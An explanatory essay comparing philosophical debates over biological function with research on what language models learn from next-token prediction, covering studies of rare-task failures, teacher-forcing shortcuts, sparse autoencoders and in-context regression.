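Neander, Millikan, Goode and Griffiths, and Bergman can all predict that the frog will snap at a moving pellet. They differ only over whether to call it a mistake. The same disagreement arises over the philosopher Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimu, creatures that enjoy seeing red and climb a hill every morning to look for it. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the taste for red spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents a place free of snorf. Pietroski thinks it represents red, and points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan can also predict this, and can call it an error.

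Two descriptions of what a mechanism does are rivals only if they predict different behaviour or different internal structure in some situation, which can be one the animal's ancestors never faced. Even if every small, dark, moving thing had been a fly for millions of years, an experimenter could still show a frog a moving pellet or a motionless fly. If frogs recognised flies as such, they should ignore the pellet and eat the motionless fly. In fact, they snap at the pellet and will starve with motionless flies beside them.

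The same words can pass or fail the test depending on what they mean. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. "The magnets detect places with little oxygen" could mean that the bacteria respond to oxygen itself. That conflicts with the claim that they respond to magnetism, and we can use a bar magnet to test which is right, because it will lead the bacteria up to their deaths. But the sentence could also mean that following the magnetic field usually took the bacteria's ancestors to places with little oxygen. The bar magnet is no evidence against this second claim, which is compatible with the bacteria responding to magnetism.

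Internal structure can sometimes distinguish two descriptions that fit the same behaviour. A frog could snap at flies and flee from large shadows whether it had a single visual channel, with the brain sorting prey from predators later, or several channels from the start. Lettvin and colleagues found that the four kinds of fibre end in four separate layers of the frog's visual brain. When they cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months, the fibres grew back into the correct layers. The division isn't perfectly sharp, since some fibres respond partly to edges and partly to small curved objects. But it is good evidence against a description such as "the eye transmits the brightness of each point", which predicts a single kind of signal.

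Testing frogs with pellets shows what they respond to now, but not why the detector spread. To learn what selection favoured, biologists also need evidence about what ancestral frogs ate and how much it helped them. If biologists agree that the eye responded to size, darkness and movement, and that these responses helped the frog catch food, they agree about the mechanism, even if they disagree about which effect to call its function.

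## Next-token prediction: what a language model is trained to do

A language model, unlike a frog, has a written objective. In the first and longest stage of training, the objective is to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). People who agree on the formula for this objective still disagree about what a model learns from it.

### The formula

For a passage of *n* tokens, the loss is:

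*L*(θ) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁; θ)

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, and *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁ are all the tokens before it.
- *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- log is the natural logarithm, which is 0 for a probability of 1 and falls further below 0 as the probability shrinks.
- Σ adds up the results for every position, 1/*n* turns the sum into an average, and the minus sign makes it a positive penalty.

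In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) write the objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise, without the minus sign or the average.

Suppose the model has read "The frog ate" and the text continues "the fly." The model gives a probability of 0.5 to "the", then 0.2 to "fly" and 0.8 to the full stop. The three penalties are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.84. If training raises the probability of "fly" to 0.4, the penalty for that token falls to 0.92 and the loss to 0.61.

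Researchers call this quantity the cross-entropy when they average it over all the text. Suppose "The frog ate the" continues with "fly" 80% of the time and with "worm" 20% of the time. A model that gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 at that point. A model that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.64, and one that gives 0.5 to each has a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

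The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, not on how it arrives at them. A model that looked them up in an enormous table would have the same loss as one that worked them out from facts about frogs, provided both gave every token the same probability.

### Four descriptions of the same task

At least four descriptions of the task fit this formula:

| What the model learns to do | Mechanism to expect | Failures to expect |
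|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the word statistics of its training text | Stored frequencies of words and phrases | Errors when the right answer is an unusual piece of text |
| Model the people who wrote the text | Estimates of what a writer knows, wants and is likely to get wrong | Repeating a writer's mistake when the model could have given the correct fact |
| Model the world they wrote about | Internal stand-ins for objects and events that change as the story does | Errors about things that people rarely write down, but not from a mere change of wording |
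| Learn from whatever the current passage contains | General procedures for finding a pattern and continuing it | Errors when the passage has too few examples, even if the pattern is simple |

Suppose a traveller who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia writes "We spent a week in the capital, Sydney." At the last word, a model that predicts "Canberra" is penalised more than one that predicts "Sydney". A model that tracked only facts about the world would do badly here. It could do better by also tracking the writer, since earlier mistakes in the same text could help it predict this one.

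These descriptions can be compatible. A model could match the word statistics by tracking the world, just as a frog gets food by responding to small, dark, moving things. The two descriptions conflict only if "reproducing word statistics" means that the model contains nothing except stored frequencies. That stronger claim predicts different behaviour, since such a model should fail on a familiar problem in unfamiliar words. Learning from context is easiest to isolate with artificial data, such as regression problems placed inside a prompt.

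### Predicting failures from the objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) make the clearest attempt to predict a language model's behavior from this objective. "Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it. McCoy and colleagues recommend studying a language model as a biologist might study birds that hide seeds. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year, so a biologist would expect them to remember places well. They do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely less on stored seeds.

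For a language model, the problem consists of the training task, the training text and the tools available to the network. From these, McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones. They also predicted that models would do worse when the right answer was improbable text, even on tasks with only one right answer, where probability should not matter. They expected the probability of the input to have a weaker effect.

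Their argument about improbable answers uses Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises:

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The first term measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. In a task with one right answer, the first term should be zero for every wrong answer. But if a model has learned the task imperfectly, the first term will be above zero for some wrong answers, and the second term then favours the common ones.

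One of their tests shows how this works using a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They took the sentence "Well, if they don't come, so be it", changed "come" to "code", enciphered it and asked models to decode it. Suppose a model scores the coded letters as a 0.9 match for "code" and a 0.1 match for "come", but "come" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. Multiplying each word's match by its relative likelihood gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "code" and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for "come", so the model answers "come". If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the match for "come" would be 0 and its higher likelihood wouldn't matter. In the experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave the expected word more often than the correct one.

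McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a model has to solve, at what Marr called the computational level. They expect the model to behave as though it performed this calculation, but they don't claim that it does.

They tested the two models on eleven tasks. GPT-4 did much better on the common version of a task than on a rare one:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 82% (one place) | 2% (two places) |
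| Join letters from a list of words | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Multiply and add | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (a similar formula with no use) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse order) |

Sorting numbers served as a control. Mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common on web pages, and GPT-4 scored 82% on one and 80% on the other, so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

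"Embers of Autoregression" varied the probability of the answer by taking 100 sentences from a news service, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the words to make a third, even less probable set. GPT-4 correctly decoded a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% of the time when it was a shuffled one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for ordinary sentences and 53% for shuffled ones. Its errors on rare ciphers were often famous lines, and it decoded one sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be".

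These results count strongly against the idea that GPT-4 had learned a general procedure for shift ciphers, which would work as well for shifts of two places as for shifts of one. They are weaker evidence about the training objective, because almost any learner does worse on tasks it has seldom practised, whatever its objective. GPT-4's poorer performance on rare tasks therefore comes largely from its training text. Its preference for probable answers is closer to what we should expect from next-token prediction in particular, but people also misread unexpected words as expected ones, so the preference isn't unique to language models.

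The forward argument also has a grain problem. To say that a task is rare, one must first decide what counts as a task. If "decode a shift cipher" is a single task, it has a single frequency, and one would expect GPT-4 to score the same on one-place and two-place shifts. McCoy and colleagues counted each shift separately, and GPT-4's scores show that this was the right grain for that model, which they could not have learned from the formula. Even at this grain, the fit was imperfect. The 13-place shift is by far the most common on the web pages they searched, yet GPT-4 did better with one-place and three-place shifts. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from those pages.

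### From o1 to the models of 2026

OpenAI trained o1, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. A follow-up paper by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 had nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks. It scored 100% on the common task of joining first letters and 99.9% on the rare task of joining second letters.

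Improbable answers still lowered o1's accuracy, which on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also generated far more tokens of hidden working for second letters than for first letters, although it was almost equally accurate on both.

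McCoy and colleagues regard this as support for their approach, because o1 had probably gone through both kinds of training and showed signs of both. This is reasonable, but it makes the approach harder to refute, because one can attribute any improvement to the training in reasoning and any remaining weakness to next-token prediction. A sharper prediction would specify beforehand how much of each effect should remain after a given amount of each kind of training.

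Both studies tested models that are now old. Some later studies used different tasks to test for the same weakness. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

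Every model did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the original puzzles and 74.2% of the easy ones, while Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%. The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model improved on these, with o3 going from 75% to 80% and o1 from 50% to 59%. The models could evidently do some of the reasoning they had failed at when the wording resembled a famous puzzle.

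Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove this tendency. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the scores of two small models trained this way fell when a question's premises contradicted familiar facts, one from 74.8% to 41.2% and the other from 64.2% to 36.0%. It concludes that the models recite instead of reasoning. The drop shows only that familiar facts interfere with reasoning, which can also happen in a system that reasons.

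Work on ciphers has continued, mostly with older or smaller models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate better instructions, which helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to continue from *z* back to *a*. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. (This is the psychologist Thomas Griffiths, not the philosopher Paul Griffiths.) The strings contained no evidence for any shift, yet each model favoured some shifts over others, and their preferences differed. All the models learned by predicting tokens, so the objective alone can't explain these differences.

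The strongest current models rarely fail at simple text manipulation. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy. They wrote four versions of each task and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, which include reversing and sorting, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5%. Gemini's score fell to 55.1% when the researchers had it reason less before answering, so much of this reliability depends on working through the steps.

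The older pattern still appears in about 8% of the wrong answers, where a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. That is less than 1% of all the answers, though only some of the questions could lead to this kind of mistake. Kelly and colleagues didn't vary how probable the right answers were, so their results don't show whether the effect that remained in o1 has disappeared.

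### How a system was made and what it is

McCoy and colleagues urged people to think of a language model doing mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". In February 2026 the writer Scott Alexander argued against this way of speaking in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which criticizes people who call AI systems "just" next-token predictors. Some defenders reply that companies also train their models in other ways. Alexander thinks the description is misleading even without that reply, because it confuses the process that shaped a system with what happens inside it.

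He compares several levels in people and in AI. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, as companies shape AI systems for profit. Evolution also gave people ways of learning, and according to the theory of predictive coding, the most important of these trains the brain to better predict what it will sense next. Next-token prediction does a similar job in a language model. In both cases, the learning process builds structures that can do other things. A person working out a sum isn't thinking about reproduction or about predicting sensations, although both helped produce the brain that does the sum.

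His example from inside a model is an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters the line has used so far. It represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares it with the line's full length by, in effect, rotating the curve. Claude is literally predicting the next token here, but it does not do so by looking up which token usually follows the last one.

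Alexander is right that one can't infer a mechanism from an objective. It would be the same mistake to conclude that every desire is a desire for children because selection favoured reproduction. But his claim that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model" needs more evidence than he gives. The line-break study shows that Claude calculates a fact about the layout of a page instead of consulting a table of word frequencies. Since that fact is only about layout, the study can't show how the model represents tigers or chameleons. The comparison with the brain also relies on predictive coding, which is one theory of how brains learn.

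Alexander disagrees with McCoy and colleagues less than it first seems. He accepts that people and AI systems will have different strengths and weaknesses because of the particular things they had to predict. McCoy and colleagues say they don't expect a language model's objective to explain every one of its properties. Both can accept that GPT-4 used a real procedure to decode a one-place cipher and that its training explains why the procedure failed on a two-place cipher. They disagree mainly about what to call the system, much as philosophers disagree about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

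### When the form of training limits what a model learns

Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a good enough next-token predictor could reproduce any pattern of text, including the text of someone who plans. This is because the probability of any sequence equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The claim that a system can't plan because it writes one token at a time is therefore a weak argument that the objective constrains the mechanism, though there is a better one.

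The other weak argument is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. This problem arises when the model generates text, because each new token depends on the tokens it has already produced. The model may still have learned a good plan, and a program that checks the model's output and backs up after an error might recover that plan.

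Bachmann and Nagarajan examined teacher forcing, the standard practice of showing the model the correct earlier tokens at each step of training, even when it would have written different ones. They designed a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star. The model gets the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the links between points, and must write out the path from start to goal. The easy way is to work backwards from the goal, since only one path leads back to the centre.

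Suppose the correct path is 4, 17, 62, 35, where 4 is the centre and 35 is the goal. When the model predicts 62 in training, 17 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the one link that leads outward from 17 and can ignore the goal. It can predict 35 from 62 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues. The cheat doesn't work for 17, because several links lead out from the centre. To get that token right on a new puzzle, the model has to work out the whole path first, but once it has learned the cheat, the later tokens no longer train it to do this.

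The models learned their 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, they chose the first step at random, so with five arms they were right about one time in five. This happened with two kinds of network, including a large pretrained one. When given a wrong first step, the models usually followed that path to its end, as one would expect if they had learned the cheat.

Two changes to the training helped some models learn the puzzle. One was to ask for the path in reverse, from goal to start. The other was to replace the correct earlier tokens with dummy ones, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. This second method often failed because the models couldn't fit even the training examples, but it worked well on some easier puzzles.

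Reversal is the more revealing change because the puzzles stay the same, and the model still predicts one token at a time and is given the correct earlier ones. In either direction, a model that had learned the whole solution would have a loss of zero, and so would one that used the cheat and memorised the first steps of its training examples. The order of the tokens affects which of these solutions training finds, even though both have the same loss. The constraint therefore comes from the combination of the objective, teacher forcing and the form of the data, through the model's inductive bias.

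McCoy and colleagues had linked language models' failures to rare tasks and improbable text. In the star puzzle, the model fails no matter how many examples it is trained on, so a lack of training examples can't be the reason.

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, extended the argument to tasks with many right answers. In one task, each training example lists two "children" followed by the "parent" they share, and the model must produce new trios. It can do this efficiently by choosing a parent first and then two of its children, which requires learning only which children belong to which parent. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, that is 5,000 facts. But a model that predicts the tokens in order can work out the parent from the two children before it, so training does little to make it choose the parent first. It then has to learn which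 children go together, and the number of pairs is close to 250,000.

They scored models on the share of answers that were valid, new and different from one another. Training a two-billion-parameter model to predict several tokens at once raised this score nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks, and the model copied its training data less. For three of the tasks, no reordering of the tokens would make next-token prediction easy.

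This result concerns efficiency rather than what is possible, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training data grow. They also found that small models have more trouble learning to predict several tokens at once, and that doing so increased variety only slightly on summaries of real news articles. Large language models can also get around the problem by writing down intermediate steps. A model could trace the star puzzle backwards in its working and then give the path in the right order, without having to plan it silently. The experiments show that teacher forcing can lead a model to learn a narrow shortcut, but it is still unclear how often this happens in large models trained on varied text.

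### Later training adds other objectives

Companies continue to train a model after it has learned to predict text. They often start with example instructions paired with good responses, then use rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Predicting the words of a good response can use the same formula as before, on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. Rewards can allow for different wordings of the same answer. Suppose someone asks for 17 × 6 and the reference text reads "102". Next-token prediction penalizes any probability the model puts on starting with "The answer is" instead. With a reward for correct answers, "102" and "The answer is 102" can score the same.

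*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that o1's abilities probably depend on maximising rewards as well as on reducing prediction errors. If so, "trained on next-token prediction" is a true but incomplete description of how such a model was trained.

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues set aside instruction tuning, the later training on instructions and responses, because the prediction stage is much longer and so probably shapes the model more. That was a reasonable starting point, but the length of a stage is a poor measure of its influence. GPT-4 could join the second letters of words only 3% of the time, while o1 almost never failed. The comparison isn't clean, since o1 worked through the steps before answering and GPT-4 had to answer at once. Even so, a forecast based only on the prediction stage would have missed most of the change.

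Later training also starts from what the earlier stage built. Similarly, human legs and spines descend from those of four-legged ancestors, which McCoy and colleagues use to explain why so many people have back pain. A reward can strengthen one of a model's existing ways of answering, but it can only score answers the model produces.

### Parts within parts

It is hard to settle these arguments by listing what a network contains, because its parts also come in nested sizes, as brain systems do in the two-dimensional grain problem. Such a list would favour a model of the world if it included a part for each object in a story, or stored statistics if it held only common phrases.

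As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many numbers. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of such patterns. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries, and its training penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of too many entries. Researchers then read the passages that activate an entry most strongly and guess what it represents. An entry might respond to French text, for example, or to mentions of a particular person.

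Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before they train it. If a network had one natural set of parts, a large enough dictionary should list all of them, and none should break down further. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

Leask and colleagues first moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these made the smaller dictionary's copies more accurate, which showed that it had been incomplete. Others could replace entries it already had. Simply using a bigger dictionary may not solve the problem, because many entries are themselves made of simpler patterns. Leask and colleagues found this by training a sparse autoencoder on the entries of a dictionary. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into patterns for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

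A researcher can therefore count Einstein as one part of the network or as three, depending on the dictionary. Similarly, one could describe the curve that Claude uses to count characters as a single structure or as separate parts, one for each stretch of the line. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for another way to find basic units or choose a dictionary size that suits their question. The second suggestion is close to Atkinson and Wheeler's view that psychologists can work at several grains without deciding that one is correct.

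It also means that a dictionary entry alone can't show what the network learned to do. An entry for Einstein could be part of a model of the world, or it could reflect only that certain words tend to appear together. To find out which, a researcher would have to alter the entry and see what else changes. Suppose weakening the "Germany" pattern changed the model's answers about Einstein's birthplace and first language, however the questions were worded, but didn't change its answers about relativity. That result would be hard to explain if the model had only stored phrases.

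## Regression inside a prompt: measuring which description training favours

It is hard to tell what a large language model has learned, partly because nobody can calculate exactly what each description of its task predicts. With artificial data, researchers can write each description as a formula, calculate its predictions, and check which ones a network's answers match. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with linear regression, the problem of finding the weights that relate some input numbers to an output.

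They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example consisted of eight random input numbers followed by one output. To produce the output, they multiplied each input by its own weight, summed the results, and added random noise. The eight weights stayed the same throughout a sequence, so the network could use earlier examples to predict the next output. Learning a task from a prompt in this way, without any change to the network's parameters, is called in-context learning.

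Each task was a set of eight weights. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed number of tasks at random from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and every training sequence used one of them. They varied this number, called the task diversity, up to about a million. The inputs and noise were new in every sequence, so memorising whole sequences would not have helped. The loss was the average squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs.

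### Two ways to predict the next number

The network's objective can be described narrowly, as recognising which of its training tasks produced the sequence, or broadly, as solving any linear regression whose weights come from the same normal distribution. Each description has a best possible predictor, which estimates the weights from the examples and applies them to the next input.

For the narrow description, the best estimate is a weighted average of the training tasks:

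*ŵ* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = exp(−*E*ᵢ/2σ²) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−*E*ⱼ/2σ²)

- *ŵ* is the estimate, and *w*ᵢ is the set of weights for training task *i*.
- *E*ᵢ is the total squared error that task *i* would make on the examples so far.
- σ² is the variance of the noise.
- exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets, which shrinks quickly as the error grows.
- *p*ᵢ is the probability that task *i* produced the examples. Dividing by the sum over all the tasks makes these probabilities add up to 1.

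For the broad description, the best estimate is ridge regression:

*ŵ* = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ*y*

- X is a table with one row of inputs for each example, and Xᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.
- *y* is the list of outputs.
- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- The power −1 means the inverse, which is the matrix version of dividing.

The σ²I term pulls the estimate towards zero, which keeps a few noisy examples from having too much influence. With one input instead of eight, the formula becomes Σ*xy* ÷ (Σ*x*² + σ²).

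Suppose a network with one input was trained on only two tasks, with weights of 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. A prompt contains one noisy example of the first task, in which an input of 1 produces 1.4, followed by a new input of 3, for which the correct output before noise is 3. The squared errors on the example are 0.16 for the first task and 5.76 for the second. A network that recognises which training task it has been given therefore assigns the first task almost all the probability and predicts 3.00. A network that performs ridge regression estimates a weight of 1.4/1.25 = 1.12 and predicts 3.36.

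Now suppose the prompt comes from a new task with a weight of 2, and its examples map 1 to 2 and 2 to 4. The squared errors are 5 and 45, so recognition again gives a weight of 1 and a prediction of 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression gives a weight of 10/5.25 = 1.90 and a prediction of 5.71, much closer to the right answer of 6.

### What the networks learned

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the recognition formula, predicting nearly perfectly on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. It did much better on new tasks than the recognition formula could, but no longer did as well as possible on the training tasks.

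This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by adding more training sequences without adding tasks. With up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra sequences made a network better at recognising its training tasks. With 2^15 (32,768) or more, the extra sequences brought the network closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks.

This is surprising because the training objective favours recognition. The narrow and general solutions earned the same score on two-digit sums, but here the general solution has a higher loss, and training still led to it. Each task also appeared often during training, in about 3,900 sequences in a standard run even when there were 32,768 tasks. Recognition's advantage shrinks as tasks are added, because a long list of tasks begins to resemble the whole distribution, but at the threshold the two formulas still gave clearly different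 predictions for new tasks.

A description in between might also have fitted, in which the network couldn't store so many tasks precisely and learned only roughly where they lay. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each training task in the recognition formula with a cloud of similar tasks, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this blurred formula.

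However, "solve any linear regression" is a slightly too broad description of what the networks learned. When the weights came from a more sharply peaked distribution, networks above the threshold learned the best predictor for that distribution instead of ordinary ridge regression, which means they had picked up something about how the tasks were distributed as well as how to solve them.

The threshold also depended on the network, and was between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks for a smaller transformer. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. For a larger network, the threshold was roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 tasks with 8, 16 and 32 inputs respectively. It therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, while the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially.

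### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to explain why training would ever favour the solution with the higher loss. They trained transformers to do regression, predict the next ball drawn from an urn, and classify items. On each problem, the networks moved between a narrow solution, which relied on the training tasks, and a general one. Wurgaft and colleagues call these memorising and generalising.

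Their explanation is that the narrow solution has a lower loss but is more complex, because it needs a list of all the training tasks. The general solution needs no list. Early in training, a bias towards simple solutions favours the general one. As training continues, evidence builds up that the narrow solution predicts better, and this can eventually outweigh its complexity. The formula for the odds is:

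η = γ*N*¹⁻ᵅΔ*L* − *C*, where *C* = (*K*₁ᵝ − *K*₂ᵝ) × log 2

- η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the narrow solution. It is zero when the two solutions are equally favoured.
- *N* is the number of training steps.
- Δ*L* is how much lower the narrow solution's loss is on the training tasks.
- *K*₁ and *K*₂ measure the complexity of the narrow and general solutions, so *C* is the penalty for the narrow solution's extra complexity.
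- α, β and γ are constants that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to the networks' behaviour. They control how much less each further step counts, how heavily complexity counts, and how heavily the loss counts.

The formula treats a network's prediction as a mixture of the two solutions' predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + *e*^−η) on the narrow solution.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, Δ*L* is 0.1 and *C* is 10:

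| Training steps | γ*N*¹⁻ᵅΔ*L* | η | Weight on the narrow solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

Suppose doubling the number of tasks raises *C* to 20 and lowers Δ*L* to 0.08. The solutions then reach equal weight at 62,500 steps instead of 10,000. With enough tasks, training may end before the network switches to the narrow solution. In experiments on urns, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks.

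They tested the formula on 72 combinations of problem, network width and other settings, each with 11 training runs. They fitted the three constants using 80% of the combinations of training length and task diversity, and kept the rest for checking. For regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. Removing any of the constants made the fit worse.

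The fit is impressive, but it depends on how one measures complexity. Ideally, *K* would be the length of the shortest program that carries out a solution, but nobody can compute that length. Wurgaft and colleagues instead compressed Python code for each solution, along with any list of tasks it needed, and used the compressed size. In three of the classification settings, this made the general solution look too simple, so they multiplied the size of its code by five. They acknowledge that a short Python program may be hard for a transformer to carry out.

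The formula helps explain why network size matters. Wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity and so relied more on the narrow solution. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that enlarging a small network raised its threshold.

### A network that cannot store the tasks

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. Linear attention is a stripped-down version of the part of a transformer that compares items in a sequence. They calculated the gap between its error on new tasks and its error on training tasks. With large networks, long prompts, plenty of training data and no noise, the result is:

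gap = 1 − *k*/*d* if *k* is less than *d*, and 0 otherwise

Here *k* is the number of training tasks and *d* is the number of inputs. The outputs have a variance of 1, so a gap of 1 is as large as the variation in the outputs. With 100 inputs, the gap is 0.75 for 25 tasks, 0.25 for 75 tasks, and zero for 100 or more.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Twenty-five tasks span at most 25 of the 100 independent directions in which the weights could vary, so training provides no information about the other 75. Once the tasks cover every direction, the network can handle new tasks. A network using the recognition formula would need exponentially many tasks to do as well.

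For eight inputs, this theory would put the transition at eight tasks, whereas the transformer's threshold was more than 16,000. The first figure marks where the gap closes, and the second marks where extra training begins to favour ridge regression. The networks also differ. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that linear attention can't carry out the recognition formula exactly, however long it trains. Transformers can implement more solutions, so the same data can lead them to a narrower one.

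Other learning methods also become more general as tasks are added. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the same regression problem and the same two formulas, but replaces the transformer with kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between prompts. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel method with one that learns its own features, on a related problem. Adding tasks narrowed the gap in accuracy between training tasks and new ones for both methods. The kernel method became less accurate on its training tasks as it improved on new ones, while the feature-learning method mainly improved on new ones.

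### Whether the general solution lasts

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, having found that networks could move closer to both formulas at once, but faster towards recognition. Suppose a network's distance from ridge regression falls from 2 to 1 while its distance from recognition falls from 10 to 4. Anyone measuring only the first distance would conclude that the network was simply becoming more general.

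Wurgaft and colleagues think all the networks they tested would probably switch if trained for long enough. But under their formula, the general solution can also last indefinitely if there are so many tasks that the two solutions make nearly the same predictions. Their evidence shows that one needs to measure both distances, but it doesn't establish that all their networks would switch. They used at most 4,096 tasks, and some of their networks had not switched by the end of training. Raventós and colleagues had trained their smaller network for two million steps without any change in its threshold.

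Cagnetta and Christensen give a theoretical reason to expect a switch. They studied a version of the urn problem in which each document consists of words drawn at random from one of a fixed set of topics. A narrow solution has to learn how common each word is in each topic, which takes about 16,000 numbers for 32 words and 512 topics. The general solution estimates how common a word is by counting it in the current document. A network can learn this rule by fitting about 1,000 numbers, however many topics there are.

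The theory predicts that the general solution will appear first if there are enough topics, because it takes less data to learn. It also predicts that the narrow solution will take over once the training data contain more words than it has numbers to learn. The behaviour of transformers closely matched both predictions, and unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, Cagnetta and Christensen did not fit any constants to it. They conclude that the switch is inevitable as the training data grow, unless something limits the network or its training.

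They also object to calling the narrow solution "memorising", because it stores the topics, not the training documents, and still works on new documents about those topics. This correction is useful because it means that both solutions generalise, but to different ranges of cases.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar contrast in another simplified network. With 10 training tasks, the loss on new tasks rose during training, but with 100 it fell steadily. The training loss fell in both cases, so it did not indicate which solution the network was learning.

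Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in the number of training chains, where others had looked for one. The chains were Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognise the ones it was trained on. With more, it first learned a rule that worked for any chain, and later began to recognise the training chains. Above about 7,000, they expect the general rule to last indefinitely because the network can't store that many chains. They extrapolated this figure from how quickly the delay before the switch grew with the number of chains, so it is less certain than the lower threshold.

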